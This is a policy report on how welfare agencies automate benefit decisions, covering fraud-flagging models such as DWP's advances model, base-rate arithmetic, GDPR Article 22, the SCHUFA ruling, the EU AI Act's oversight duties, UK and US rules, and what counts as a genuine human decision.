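# Algorithmic Welfare Decisions and the Human Final Decision Maker

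## What welfare agencies automate and where a person decides

Welfare agencies pay pensions, unemployment and disability benefits, help with rent, and food assistance. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) serves around 23 million people and spent £309.5 billion on benefits in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation*. Agencies have used computers to calculate payments for decades. They now also use software to read documents, compare records, rank people by need and pick out claims that look wrong. *Humans in the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) lists tasks ranging from data entry to decisions about eligibility and the allocation of care. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds that governments use artificial intelligence in welfare largely for client support, back-office processing and fraud detection.

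Most agencies say that a person makes the final decision. A caseworker is the official who examines a claim and grants, refuses, changes or stops a benefit. The final decision maker is the person whose decision takes legal effect, whatever a system recommended. Usually the caseworker is also the final decision maker. In some schemes, though, software decides most claims, and no official is involved unless the claimant objects.

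### One claim, from application to appeal

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people with little or no income. Claimants apply online and send in evidence. In some welfare systems, software may handle such evidence before any official does. For example, Michigan's health department is deploying a tool that scans pay stubs and enters the figures, which a person can verify afterwards, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

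The next step is data matching, in which software compares the claim with records that other bodies hold. Matching continues after payments start, and a recent law lets DWP require banks to report accounts that meet set "eligibility indicators". After a match, DWP still decides through its ordinary processes whether to suspend payment or change the award, according to the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG).

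Assessment turns the facts into an amount. Regulations fix the formula, so software can do the calculation, but a caseworker has to settle facts that no database holds, such as whether two people at one address live as a couple. The decision follows, and the first payment arrives some weeks after the application. A claimant who cannot wait can ask for an advance. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public transparency record, describes a statistical model that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and refers high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them.

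Checks continue throughout a claim. In a Targeted Case Review, officials recheck whether a Universal Credit award is correct. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) say that millions of claimants will face a review in the coming years. Their interviews with 22 people who had been through one raised significant questions about fair process. In 2024-25, one in five reviewed claims was incorrect, fewer than DWP had expected, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). DWP is now testing an AI model to choose which claims to review and says that staff will make all the decisions, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

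To challenge a decision, a claimant needs to know both the rules and how DWP applied them, as CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2023) argues. DWP has no separate route for challenging a refused advance when the model prompted the check. The employee who refused the advance does not know the model was involved, so the claimant is unlikely to find out.

### Entitlement, scarce help and selection for checks

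The software along this path does three different jobs, and a mistake means something different in each.

Deciding eligibility and amount means working out what the law gives a particular person, so anyone with the facts and the rules can show that a decision is legally wrong. Sweden's Board of Student Finance uses a system that combines its own records with tax and personal data and decides most student aid cases without an official. Staff need to step in only on appeal, according to ALAIT's *Predictive Analytics in the Allocation and Monitoring of State Transfer Payments*, a 2025 dossier from an Austrian government-funded research project.

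Rationing scarce help means deciding who gets it first or who gets the most. Universal Credit claimants write to their case managers through an online journal, and DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a model that uses the wording of a message to predict whether its writer may be at risk of harm, so that staff can answer urgent messages sooner. There are about two million messages a month, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025). No statute sets the order in which staff should answer them. Rationing can be hard to separate from entitlement. Arkansas, for example, used an algorithm to set hours of home care under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, and thousands of residents lost hours, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*.

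Selecting claims to check for fraud or error does not formally change entitlement. The advances model is the clearest current example. Official statements about such tools need close reading. In October 2026 a minister said in answer to a question that DWP does not use machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That statement is compatible with a model that refers requests to an employee who can refuse payment.

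### Why agencies adopt such systems

Most accounts give workload as the first reason welfare agencies automate. The National Audit Office reports that Britain's population is ageing, more claimants have complex needs, and the government expects DWP to become more productive. In the United States, Medicaid and SNAP, the national food assistance programme, will have stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility rechecks in 2027. Allison Buffett of the Bipartisan Policy Center told Axios that states are giving some of those time-consuming tasks to AI instead of government workers.

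Payment errors also give agencies a financial reason to automate. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that the US payment error rate for SNAP, which is overpayments plus underpayments as a share of benefits paid, was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. It adds that most states with rates of 6% or above will eventually have to fund part of the benefits themselves. In Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), Rebecca Plevin traces many of the errors to a confusing application process. DWP put its overpayments at 3.2% of spending, or £9.9 billion, in figures summarised in the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). Some officials also describe an arms race over fraud. Chad Bungard, of the US Social Security Administration's watchdog, told Graham (2026), in *AI ‘is changing the game’ in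 fraud threats and prevention efforts*, that both government and criminals are turning to AI.

A less prominent argument for automation is consistency. Two caseworkers can treat similar claims differently, and claimants who write well or have connections tend to do better. In *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Frota (2026), of the International Labour Office, accepts that digital systems can correct such biases and help staff make consistent decisions. Frota also observes that the push to automate usually comes from attempts to save money under austerity.

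The savings that agencies can trace to a model are sometimes small. Schofield, DWP's most senior official, writes in the letter *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025) that the advances model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from around 7,000 requests that staff rejected. The department has promised £14.6 billion from all its work on fraud, error and debt by 2030-31. Schofield argues that DWP's controls as a whole prevented far more fraud indirectly. That may well be right, but the *Welfare trends report* (2026) from the OBR, the budget watchdog, attributes the recent fall in fraud and error partly to new policies and partly to the shrinking share of people who first claimed during the pandemic, when checks were looser. GAO, the US federal audit office, says in *Fraud and Improper Payments* (2026) that AI will deliver its benefits only with good data and a skilled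 workforce.

Not every agency automates fraud detection. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development stated in July 2026 that it uses no AI or automated system to detect benefit fraud (*Official Information Act request*, 2026).

### Fixed rules, learned models and language models

AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, which draws on research in eight European countries, describes systems ranging from static decision trees to risk scoring and large language models. The type of system a caseworker uses strongly affects what they can check.

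Fixed rules are instructions that people wrote, such as "if income is below this line and there are two children, pay that amount." A person can read the rule, compare it with the law and redo the sum. Frota's example is Portugal's online benefit calculators, which let citizens work out their entitlement from the same legal formula that the administration applies. Checking the rule doesn't show whether the facts fed into it are true. Serbia's welfare registry, for example, counted cars that their owners had long since sold for scrap. Checking also requires someone who can read and understand the rule. In the Arkansas case, Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued the state, eventually worked out the algorithm himself; he told Axios that for more than a year and a half nobody on staff could explain how it worked.

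Developers train a learned model on old claims with known outcomes, and it finds combinations of characteristics that went with fraud, error or need. It usually produces a risk score, which ranks claims by their estimated chance of fraud or error. A specialist can replicate simple models, such as the regression formulas many poorer countries use to estimate household poverty, although Frota notes that households rarely know the formula and that Colombia kept key parameters confidential. In more complex models, the logic exists only as numerical weights, so a caseworker can check the facts of a claim and reach an independent view of it but cannot trace why it scored high. Errors show up when someone compares scores with investigation results across many cases. This test is imperfect because the results come from earlier human decisions. DWP trained its advances model on past outcomes, so if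 reviewers wrongly refused some honest people, the model may have learned to pick out others like them. Outsiders can check even less, because DWP withholds the model's architecture and datasets under a freedom of information exemption.

Language models can summarise a long file, draft a letter or answer a caseworker's question about the rules. Some US states already run AI-assisted chatbots for Medicaid claimants. The caseworker can check each sentence of a summary against the file, and each stated rule against the regulation. Omissions are harder to spot, because finding out that a summary left out a doctor's letter requires reading the file, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Language models can also invent facts, which are worded no differently from true ones. The urgent-message tool at DWP also reads text, but it only classifies messages and writes nothing, so it belongs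 with the learned models.

### Flags and the errors in them

A risk score has no effect until somebody sets a threshold, the score above which the system flags a claim. A flag is a mark that sends the claim to a person for extra checks. Some flags will be false positives, meaning correct claims that the system marks as wrong or fraudulent. A false negative is a wrong or fraudulent claim that it lets through. (ALAIT uses the two terms the other way round, because there the test is for entitlement: an eligible person who gets nothing is a false negative.)

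The number of false flags depends mainly on the base rate, the share of all claims that have the problem. Suppose an agency has 10,000 claims and a base rate of 2%. Its model flags three-quarters of the claims that have the problem and 5% of those that don't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 200 claims with fraud or error | 150 | 50 (false negatives) |
| 9,800 correct claims | 490 (false positives) | 9,310 |

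The model flags 640 claims, of which 150 contain the problem, so its precision is 23%. More than three in four flagged claimants have done nothing wrong, even though the model looks accurate by most ordinary standards. A higher threshold for flagging claims would spare many of them but let more bad claims through.

Agencies find base rates by investigating random samples. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025 26* (2026) explains that DWP samples five or six benefits each year and carries older rates forward for others. For a benefit it has never measured, DWP assumes a rate, usually that of a similar benefit. These rates, including the 2.2% fraud level that DWP reported to UK Parliament, are proportions of spending, and the proportion of claims could differ a good deal. For advances, Schofield concedes that DWP has no formal random programme to measure the exact rate.

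It also matters whether a system is meant to detect fraud or improper payments. Under the definition GAO uses, fraud involves wilful misrepresentation, while an improper payment is any payment that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. Officials do not always separate the two. In testimony that Route Fifty quotes, Michigan's David Knezek described one case-reading tool first as targeting likely payment errors and then as targeting cases "most likely for fraud".

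### Harm before anyone decides

A flag can harm someone whose claim is valid. The mildest harm is delay. DWP calculates that flagged advance requests later approved by staff take a median of one day longer than those approved automatically. A day matters to someone with no money, and the median doesn't show how long the longest waits are. The delays also fall unevenly. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, yet reviewers rejected flagged requests from both groups at equivalent rates. The IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, reports in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it closed its inquiry with no further action after DWP showed it classified information indicating that nationality is not a factor in the model.

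In May 2020 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) set up a team to act on claims that its intelligence unit had marked as high risk, mainly because it feared organised crime. *Risky business* (Stevens, April 2022) reported that by February 2022 the team had suspended 174,000 claims and restored 5,346, about 3%. Most of the rest may have been bogus, but some may have belonged to real people who gave up, and the totals don't show how many. One member of parliament had 29 constituents with suspended payments, the longest for 11 months. A client of the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG) waited six weeks before DWP asked her for information. She supplied it within days, but six months later she was still without her benefit.

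Her difficulty was partly legal, because a claimant can appeal against a decision on entitlement, but a suspension comes before that decision. Stevens explains that if DWP refused to lift a suspension, the only remedy was judicial review, a court case about whether the authority acted lawfully.

### Where the human stands

An agency that promises human involvement may mean any of several arrangements. In one, a caseworker decides every case, while software calculates the amount or recommends an outcome, such as granting the claim, refusing it or paying a particular amount. This arrangement offers the most protection in theory, but it takes the most time.

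Some agencies have a person decide only the cases that the system flags or would refuse. DWP handles advances this way. It writes that "there is always a human intervention and decision", but it also compares flagged requests with others that it approves automatically, so the statement applies only to requests referred to a person. Because nobody reviews most of the unflagged cases, an agency will miss false negatives unless it samples those cases too, as DWP does by sending a control group to its reviewers.

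A person who supervises decisions in bulk is further removed from individual cases and monitors totals and samples. Amanda Renteria, who heads the non-profit Code for America, told Axios that a sharp drop in eligibility could signal that a system needs correction. A supervisor can notice that drop without learning which families should still be receiving money. In the Swedish student aid system, a person reviews decisions only on appeal, which ALAIT points out shifts the burden of checking onto citizens. People who do not realise that a decision is wrong will not appeal, so no person will review it.

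In every arrangement, a person corrects a recommendation by overriding it, which means making a different decision. Approving a flagged claim is not quite an override, since a flag only marks the claim for checking. The main threat to both is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Caseworkers may also lose skills, and AUTO-WELF reports that many feel they are losing expertise in their own field as automated systems are introduced. Frota warns that a caseworker may formally remain in the loop but lack the authority, time, information or incentives to challenge a model.

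For advances, DWP hides the model from the reviewer, who sees no risk score and is not told that a model made the referral. The reviewer also receives random control cases mixed in with the high-risk ones. A tired reviewer therefore has no score to rely on, but reviewers also cannot notice when the model keeps flagging the wrong people.

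## When the law requires a human decision and what counts as one

A claimant's right to a human decision depends on the country and sometimes on the benefit. Some laws forbid agencies to leave certain decisions to software, while others allow it under certain conditions. Where a person must decide, legal disputes are usually about how much that person must do. The easiest way for an agency to comply is to have someone sign off on the software's output, but regulators and courts have grown suspicious of this practice.

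### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law and has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing, reducing or stopping a benefit has legal effects. Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition, so an agency must comply even if the claimant never objects. Automated processing includes fixed rules that calculate an award as well as learned models.

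Two of the three exceptions, explicit consent and necessity for a contract, rarely suit a benefits agency. The third lets EU or national law authorise automated decisions if that law also contains suitable safeguards for the people affected. German social law allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision when nothing about the case requires an official, and Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act permits automated decisions in general terms. Sweden's student aid board can therefore decide most cases without an official. The conditions are stricter when a decision relies on health data, as most disability claims do.

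An agency needs a person in the decision unless a law allows it to automate the decision fully. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that human oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider all the relevant data.

### When a score is itself the decision

The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ in the judgment, after receiving SCHUFA's information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in outline but would not disclose the factors or their weights. It also argued that it had decided nothing, because lenders make their own decisions.

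On that view, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone, because the lender that made the decision did not know how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA, which did know, had supposedly decided nothing. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost all loan applications when the score was low.

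If a caseworker refuses nearly every claim that a model scores as high risk, a claimant can argue on two grounds that the refusal was automated. One is that the caseworker's involvement was only a token gesture. The other, from SCHUFA, is that the decision was made earlier, when the model produced the score. If either argument succeeds, the agency needs a law that authorises the automated decision. The agency would be legally at fault, but the caseworker's notes may be the only evidence that could rebut the claimant's argument.

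A careful reviewer will usually agree with an accurate system, so near-total agreement does not by itself prove that she is not deciding. The model in the worked example above flagged 640 claims, of which only 150 contained a problem. A reviewer who refused 620 of them would have refused at least 470 correct claims, and it would be hard to believe that she had examined each one. If 98% of the flagged claims had contained the problem, careful review would have produced a similar refusal rate. An agency that does not know its system's precision therefore cannot tell whether its caseworkers are deciding anything.

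The SCHUFA judgment concerned credit contracts and two separate organisations. It does not settle how heavily a decision maker must rely on a score, or what happens when one authority both calculates the score and acts on it. The closest test in welfare came from Austria, where the employment service planned to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work and sort them into groups, with a counsellor taking the final decision. The data protection authority banned the system in 2020. A federal court lifted the ban, accepting that counsellors made the decisions. Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling and sent the case back because the lower court had not established how far the calculated result would determine what counsellors did.

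Dutch courts have disagreed over a similar point in employment. Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud and told the court that staff had reviewed the cases. An Amsterdam district court accepted this in 2021. In 2023 the appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew or did, and the court considered their role little more than symbolic. Under this approach, an organisation that relies on human review has to prove that it took place.

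Flags are harder to classify because a flag does not itself refuse anyone a benefit. In 2020 a court in The Hague considered SyRI, a Dutch system that selected people for investigation of possible benefit fraud. The court found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, but it struck down the legislation on human rights grounds without deciding whether such a report fell under Article 22. Whether a flag does may depend on what it triggers. Adding a file to a caseworker's queue for the afternoon has little effect, but if a flag automatically stops someone's rent money for months, there is a strong argument that the stop is an automated decision, even if a person eventually decides the claim.

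### Which benefit systems are high-risk under the AI Act

The GDPR test depends on how an agency reached a decision, while the EU's AI Act classifies systems by what they are for. Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system "high-risk", a legal category that carries duties but doesn't mean the system has been found dangerous. Point 5(a), as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. Unlike the next point, which covers credit scoring, point 5(a) has no exception for detecting financial fraud.

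The AI Act places duties on the provider, which develops or supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. An agency that builds its own model is both. The act does not cover welfare software that only carries out rules written by people, because its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. A simple benefit calculator would therefore fall under the GDPR but not the AI Act.

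The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the AI Act's high-risk category so that adding a person doesn't take a system out of it. The Act makes human oversight one of the duties for high-risk systems. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, real human involvement takes a decision outside the prohibition.

A provider can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if the system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improves work a person has already finished, or detects patterns in past decisions. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or economic situation. A fraud score for a named claimant would normally be profiling. The table combines examples from the draft with those on the European Commission's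 *Essential Services* page.

| What the system does | Draft classification | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends to a caseworker whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk | It evaluates eligibility |
| Flags possible fraud or errors for a caseworker to investigate | High-risk | A flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal |
| Sets priorities for limited home-care hours | High-risk | It influences who receives care |
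| Answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular claim | High-risk | The answers influence the decision |
| Finds general legal provisions and internal guidance | May be exempt | It does not analyse the claim |
| Summarises medical reports that the caseworker must also review | Exempt | It only condenses existing information |
| Translates an application | Exempt | The translation does not decide eligibility |
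| Recommends which official should handle a claim | Outside point 5(a) | It does not evaluate eligibility |

The fraud example matters most for current practice. The Commission says that a flag already influences access to the benefit because it determines who must go through a further step. Agencies often describe the flag as a neutral first step, after which a person takes over.

In the chatbot examples, whether the tool's work is preparatory depends on how closely its answer concerns the individual claim. A tool that gives the caseworker the text of the rule on savings is preparatory, but if its answer is that this claimant's savings are over the limit because the rule counts a joint account in full, it has done part of the assessment. The same language model could do both, depending on what the caseworker asked. Because classification follows the provider's intended purpose, a provider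 that wants the exemption would need to design and document the product for general questions only.

The exemption for summaries is the weakest. The Commission exempts them because the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding, but that review takes up the time a summary is meant to save. If an agency sets its staffing levels on the assumption that nobody opens the reports, the reason for the exemption no longer holds. Under the draft, a provider cannot escape classification simply by adding a requirement for human involvement.

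Providers assess their own systems for the exemption, but must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that legislators this year rejected a proposal to abolish that registration. Providers also gain little by dividing a product into parts, because the draft treats components that together influence an individual decision as one system.

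All of this is provisional, because the European Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026. According to the software vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will be an interpretation that courts can depart from.

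### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives in its amended version, tells providers what their systems must make possible. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be in a position to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
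- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The act qualifies the list with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". It requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, so one overseer is enough for a benefit claim.

People need information about a system to oversee it. Article 13, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider to supply instructions covering the system's tested accuracy, its known risks and the circumstances that could affect its performance. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how well the system works for particular groups. For example, the instructions for a fraud model might say that it is less accurate for self-employed people, but this warning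 is useful only if it reaches the caseworker who handles their claims.

Article 26 requires an agency, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and the necessary support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Training does not guarantee competence, since someone can take a course on the software and still not know how the law treats a lodger's rent. Reviewers also need actual authority within the agency's hierarchy. Two minutes a file would hardly be proper support, but because the article does not mention time, a claimant would have to argue that from the word "support".

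The same article also requires agencies to monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend its use. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. They must also tell claimants when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. British claimants get no such notice when the DWP model refers their advance requests to an employee.

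The articles require the overseer to have certain abilities but do not measure whether the overseer uses them. A caseworker with a working override button, a training certificate and formal authority might satisfy much of Articles 14 and 26 while approving whatever the system recommends. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is still no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias, and that compliance testing is likely to be complex. Automation bias is particularly difficult to regulate this way because a person can know about it and still be subject to it.

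The caseworker who decides a claim does not also have to oversee the model. A European agency that hid its model from caseworkers, as DWP does with advances, could have a separate team monitor the scores and outcomes and leave individual decisions to the caseworkers. The agency would then have to show that the team could change or stop the model in practice. Caseworkers would still need to be free to decide each claim.

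### The impact assessment and the new dates

*Article 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. The assessment must describe where the system fits into the agency's work, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, and how human oversight will operate. It must also set out what the agency will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. An agency that writes "a caseworker reviews all flagged claims" has only partly described its oversight, because the harm to the claimant may depend on how long the review takes and whether payments continue in the meantime.

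Legislators changed this article in 2026. To avoid duplicate work, an agency may now refer to, or copy in, the relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR already requires for risky processing. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomes the decision to keep the duty but warns that the shortcut could narrow the assessment to data protection risks. The concern is reasonable, because a model can process accurate data lawfully and securely and still leave a family without money for food while they wait for a check.

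The same amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed all the duties for Annex III systems, including those in Articles 14, 26 and 27. They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were not ready.

If a system intended for public authorities was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, its providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly after the 2027 date, in which case the duties apply earlier. The 2030 date appears in the paragraph on existing systems, so the wording does not support Cooley's description of it as the deadline for public-authority systems in general. A fraud model that first comes onto the market in January 2028 would have to comply immediately.

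The grace period for existing systems applies to the type and model of a system, not to each individual copy. An agency could therefore install a product in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply, provided that the supplier had lawfully sold the same unchanged model to someone before December 2027. Fraud models need retraining as claims and fraud change, and it is debatable when retraining amounts to a significant change in design. Agencies and suppliers have an incentive to say that it does not.

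The AI Act already requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement that overseers be competent will apply once Article 26 does. Until then, a claimant in the EU who objects to an automated refusal will rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR and on national administrative law.

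### Britain permits more automation

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. The new articles remove the general prohibition, so an organisation may now make significant decisions by purely automated means if it tells people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

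The new text defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". To judge whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This is close to the European position, but the legal consequence is different. A British agency whose caseworkers merely confirm scores may be making lawful automated decisions, as long as it admits they are automated and provides the safeguards. If it describes them as human decisions, claimants may never receive those safeguards. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so the definition could change without a new act. SCHUFA doesn't bind British courts, because it came after the Brexit transition period, but they may take it into account.

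Benefits law allowed computers to make decisions long before this. Under section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, either an official or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" may make the Secretary of State's decisions. The final decision maker can therefore be a machine. An article in the barristers' magazine Counsel argues that a fully automated process with little human oversight could breach the section, because nobody would really be responsible for the computer. The act does not specify what responsibility involves. Parliament passed it with calculations in mind, well before agencies used machine-learning models, and an official can answer for a formula more easily than for thousands of numerical weights.

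Apart from any rules on data, public law says that an official who has a discretion must not fetter it by applying a policy so rigidly that no individual case could make a difference. In British Oxygen v Minister of Technology (1970), the House of Lords accepted that a ministry could have a firm policy as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An instruction to refuse every advance request above a certain risk score would fetter discretion, since an advance is a discretionary payment. The rule helps claimants less with ordinary entitlement. If regulations fix the amount for a couple with two children, the caseworker has no discretion to fetter, and a claimant would have to show that the decision rested on a mistake of fact or law.

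Britain also has a scheme that resembles the SCHUFA arrangement, in which SCHUFA calculates a score and lenders decide. Counsel describes a DWP initiative that gives every housing benefit recipient a risk score and sends lists of claimants to local councils for review. But councils receive an instruction to review rather than a recommendation to refuse, so the comparison would be close only if the review became a formality. Few outsiders could tell whether it had. In September 2025, a public register of automated government tools listed nine in welfare administration and rated six of them as having low transparency.

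### US federal agencies work under a memorandum

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The main instrument for federal agencies is M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 to replace one from the Biden administration. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including on access to government services. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, train the people who operate them and keep suitable human oversight. People harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers. M-26-04, issued in December 2025, added rules on buying language models and left these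 requirements in place.

"Principal basis" appears to be a higher threshold than the European Commission's "materially influences". A federal agency could argue that a flag that only opens an investigation is not the principal basis of the investigator's eventual decision. The Commission rejects the equivalent argument in its draft. However, the American requirements already apply, while the European ones will not apply for at least a year.

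The memorandum binds federal agencies such as the Social Security Administration, but states run Medicaid and food assistance day to day, and food assistance has separate rules about which staff may decide. A memorandum of this kind also does not normally give a claimant a right to sue. A person who loses a benefit will usually rely on the constitutional right to a fair hearing or on the law of the particular programme.

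### A test for a real human decision

One test for a human decision is whether the person had the authority, information, competence and time to decide otherwise, and whether they considered the case. No statute contains this test in full. It combines what European data protection authorities look for with Article 26 and the British rule against fettering. An agency can usually prove that the person considered the case only from notes and logs made at the time. A decision can pass the test and still be wrong, because a conscientious official can misread a document.

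Peter and Ines are invented caseworkers whose agencies use the same model to flag housing benefit claims and recommend an outcome. Each receives a claim from a man whose bank statement shows a regular payment he did not declare. The model recommends refusal, and both refuse.

Peter gets 60 flagged claims in an eight-hour day, so he has at most eight minutes for each. His screen shows the score and the recommendation but not the bank statement. His training covered the software but not the rules on income. He can refuse a claim with one click, but he needs his supervisor's consent to approve one. The log shows that he opened the man's claim for 40 seconds and left the box for reasons blank.

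Peter's name is on the letter, and his agency would call him the final decision maker, but he fails every part of the test. He could not approve the claim on his own and had no way to know whether he should. In an EU country the refusal would very probably count as solely automated, and would be unlawful unless national law authorised it. In Britain the agency might be able to defend it as a decision made by computer under the 1998 act, but it would owe the claimant the safeguards for automated decisions. An American federal agency would have trouble describing Peter's role as suitable oversight.

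Ines reads the application and the bank statement before the system shows her its recommendation. She knows the income rules and can approve a flagged claim without asking anyone. She phones the man, who says his brother is repaying a loan, and gives him a week to send evidence. He mistakenly sends a payslip showing that the money is wages from a second job, which put him over the income limit. Ines refuses the claim and records the call, the payslip and the rule she applied. Like Peter, she has followed the recommendation, but the decision is hers. If the man had sent a loan agreement, she could have approved the claim.

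In January two of Ines's colleagues leave, and her manager raises her load to 60 claims a day. She still has her training, her access to the file and her power to approve, but she stops phoning people, and by the end of the month she writes only "agree with system" in her notes.

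## Deciding which decisions to leave to a person

Ines's agency chose to have software recommend an outcome on flagged claims, and later took away the time she needed to consider them. An agency can instead let software decide every claim, let it grant claims but not refuse them, use it only to sort the queue, or do without it. It can also choose differently for each step of the same scheme.

| Choice | What speaks for it | What it costs | Who bears an error |
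|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides every claim | Quick, cheap and the same for everyone | Nobody looks at the unusual case | Mostly the claimant, until an appeal succeeds |
| Software grants, people handle the rest | Most claimants get their money at once | Some wrong payments go out | The public, or the claimant if the agency reclaims the money |
| Software recommends, a caseworker decides | A person can depart from a bad result | Staff time on every claim, on top of the software | The claimant, if the caseworker accepts a wrong refusal |
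| Software only orders the queue | Urgent or doubtful claims reach staff sooner | Each claim takes as long as before | People placed too low for help or too high for checks |
| No software | Nothing to buy, test or explain | Slow work and uneven decisions | Claimants who wait, or who get a harsh caseworker |

Even ordering the queue can do harm, because in a scheme with too little money a low place can amount to a refusal. In Australian home care, one algorithm sets a person's funding level and another their priority category. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old Melbourne man who died during the ten-month wait the system had assigned him.

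Doing without software also produces errors, which are harder to see because nobody counts them. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) gives figures for a cash programme in Togo that ranked rural households by their mobile phone data and missed 53% of those it was meant to reach. The government's other practical option, choosing whole areas, would have missed between 55% and 67%. A survey-based formula would have missed about 37%, but Togo didn't have the household registry it required. An agency should therefore compare a system with the alternatives it could actually use.

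### The case for automation

Human assessment is slow. In October 2025, about 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged care assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. A person has to make any home visit, but software can do the calculation afterwards in seconds. It can also pay people who would never have applied, if the agency already holds the facts.

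Unaided caseworkers are also inconsistent. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, estimated that for 23% of US disability applicants, the outcome depended on which examiner got the file. Examiners receive these files more or less at random. Some of the variation follows race. Schram, Soss, Fording and Houser (2009), in *Deciding to Discipline*, gave Florida welfare staff invented cases and asked whether they would cut the client's benefits. When the file contained something discreditable, staff were more likely to punish a client with a Black-sounding name than one with a white-sounding name.

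Tired people also make slips, such as misreading a date or copying last year's rate into this year's award. A tested program does not, and its owner can run it on thousands of invented claims before using it on a real one, which no agency can do with the judgement of its staff. If the program turns out to be wrong, the agency can correct it once and look up everyone it affected, whereas the errors of 500 caseworkers are scattered through the files.

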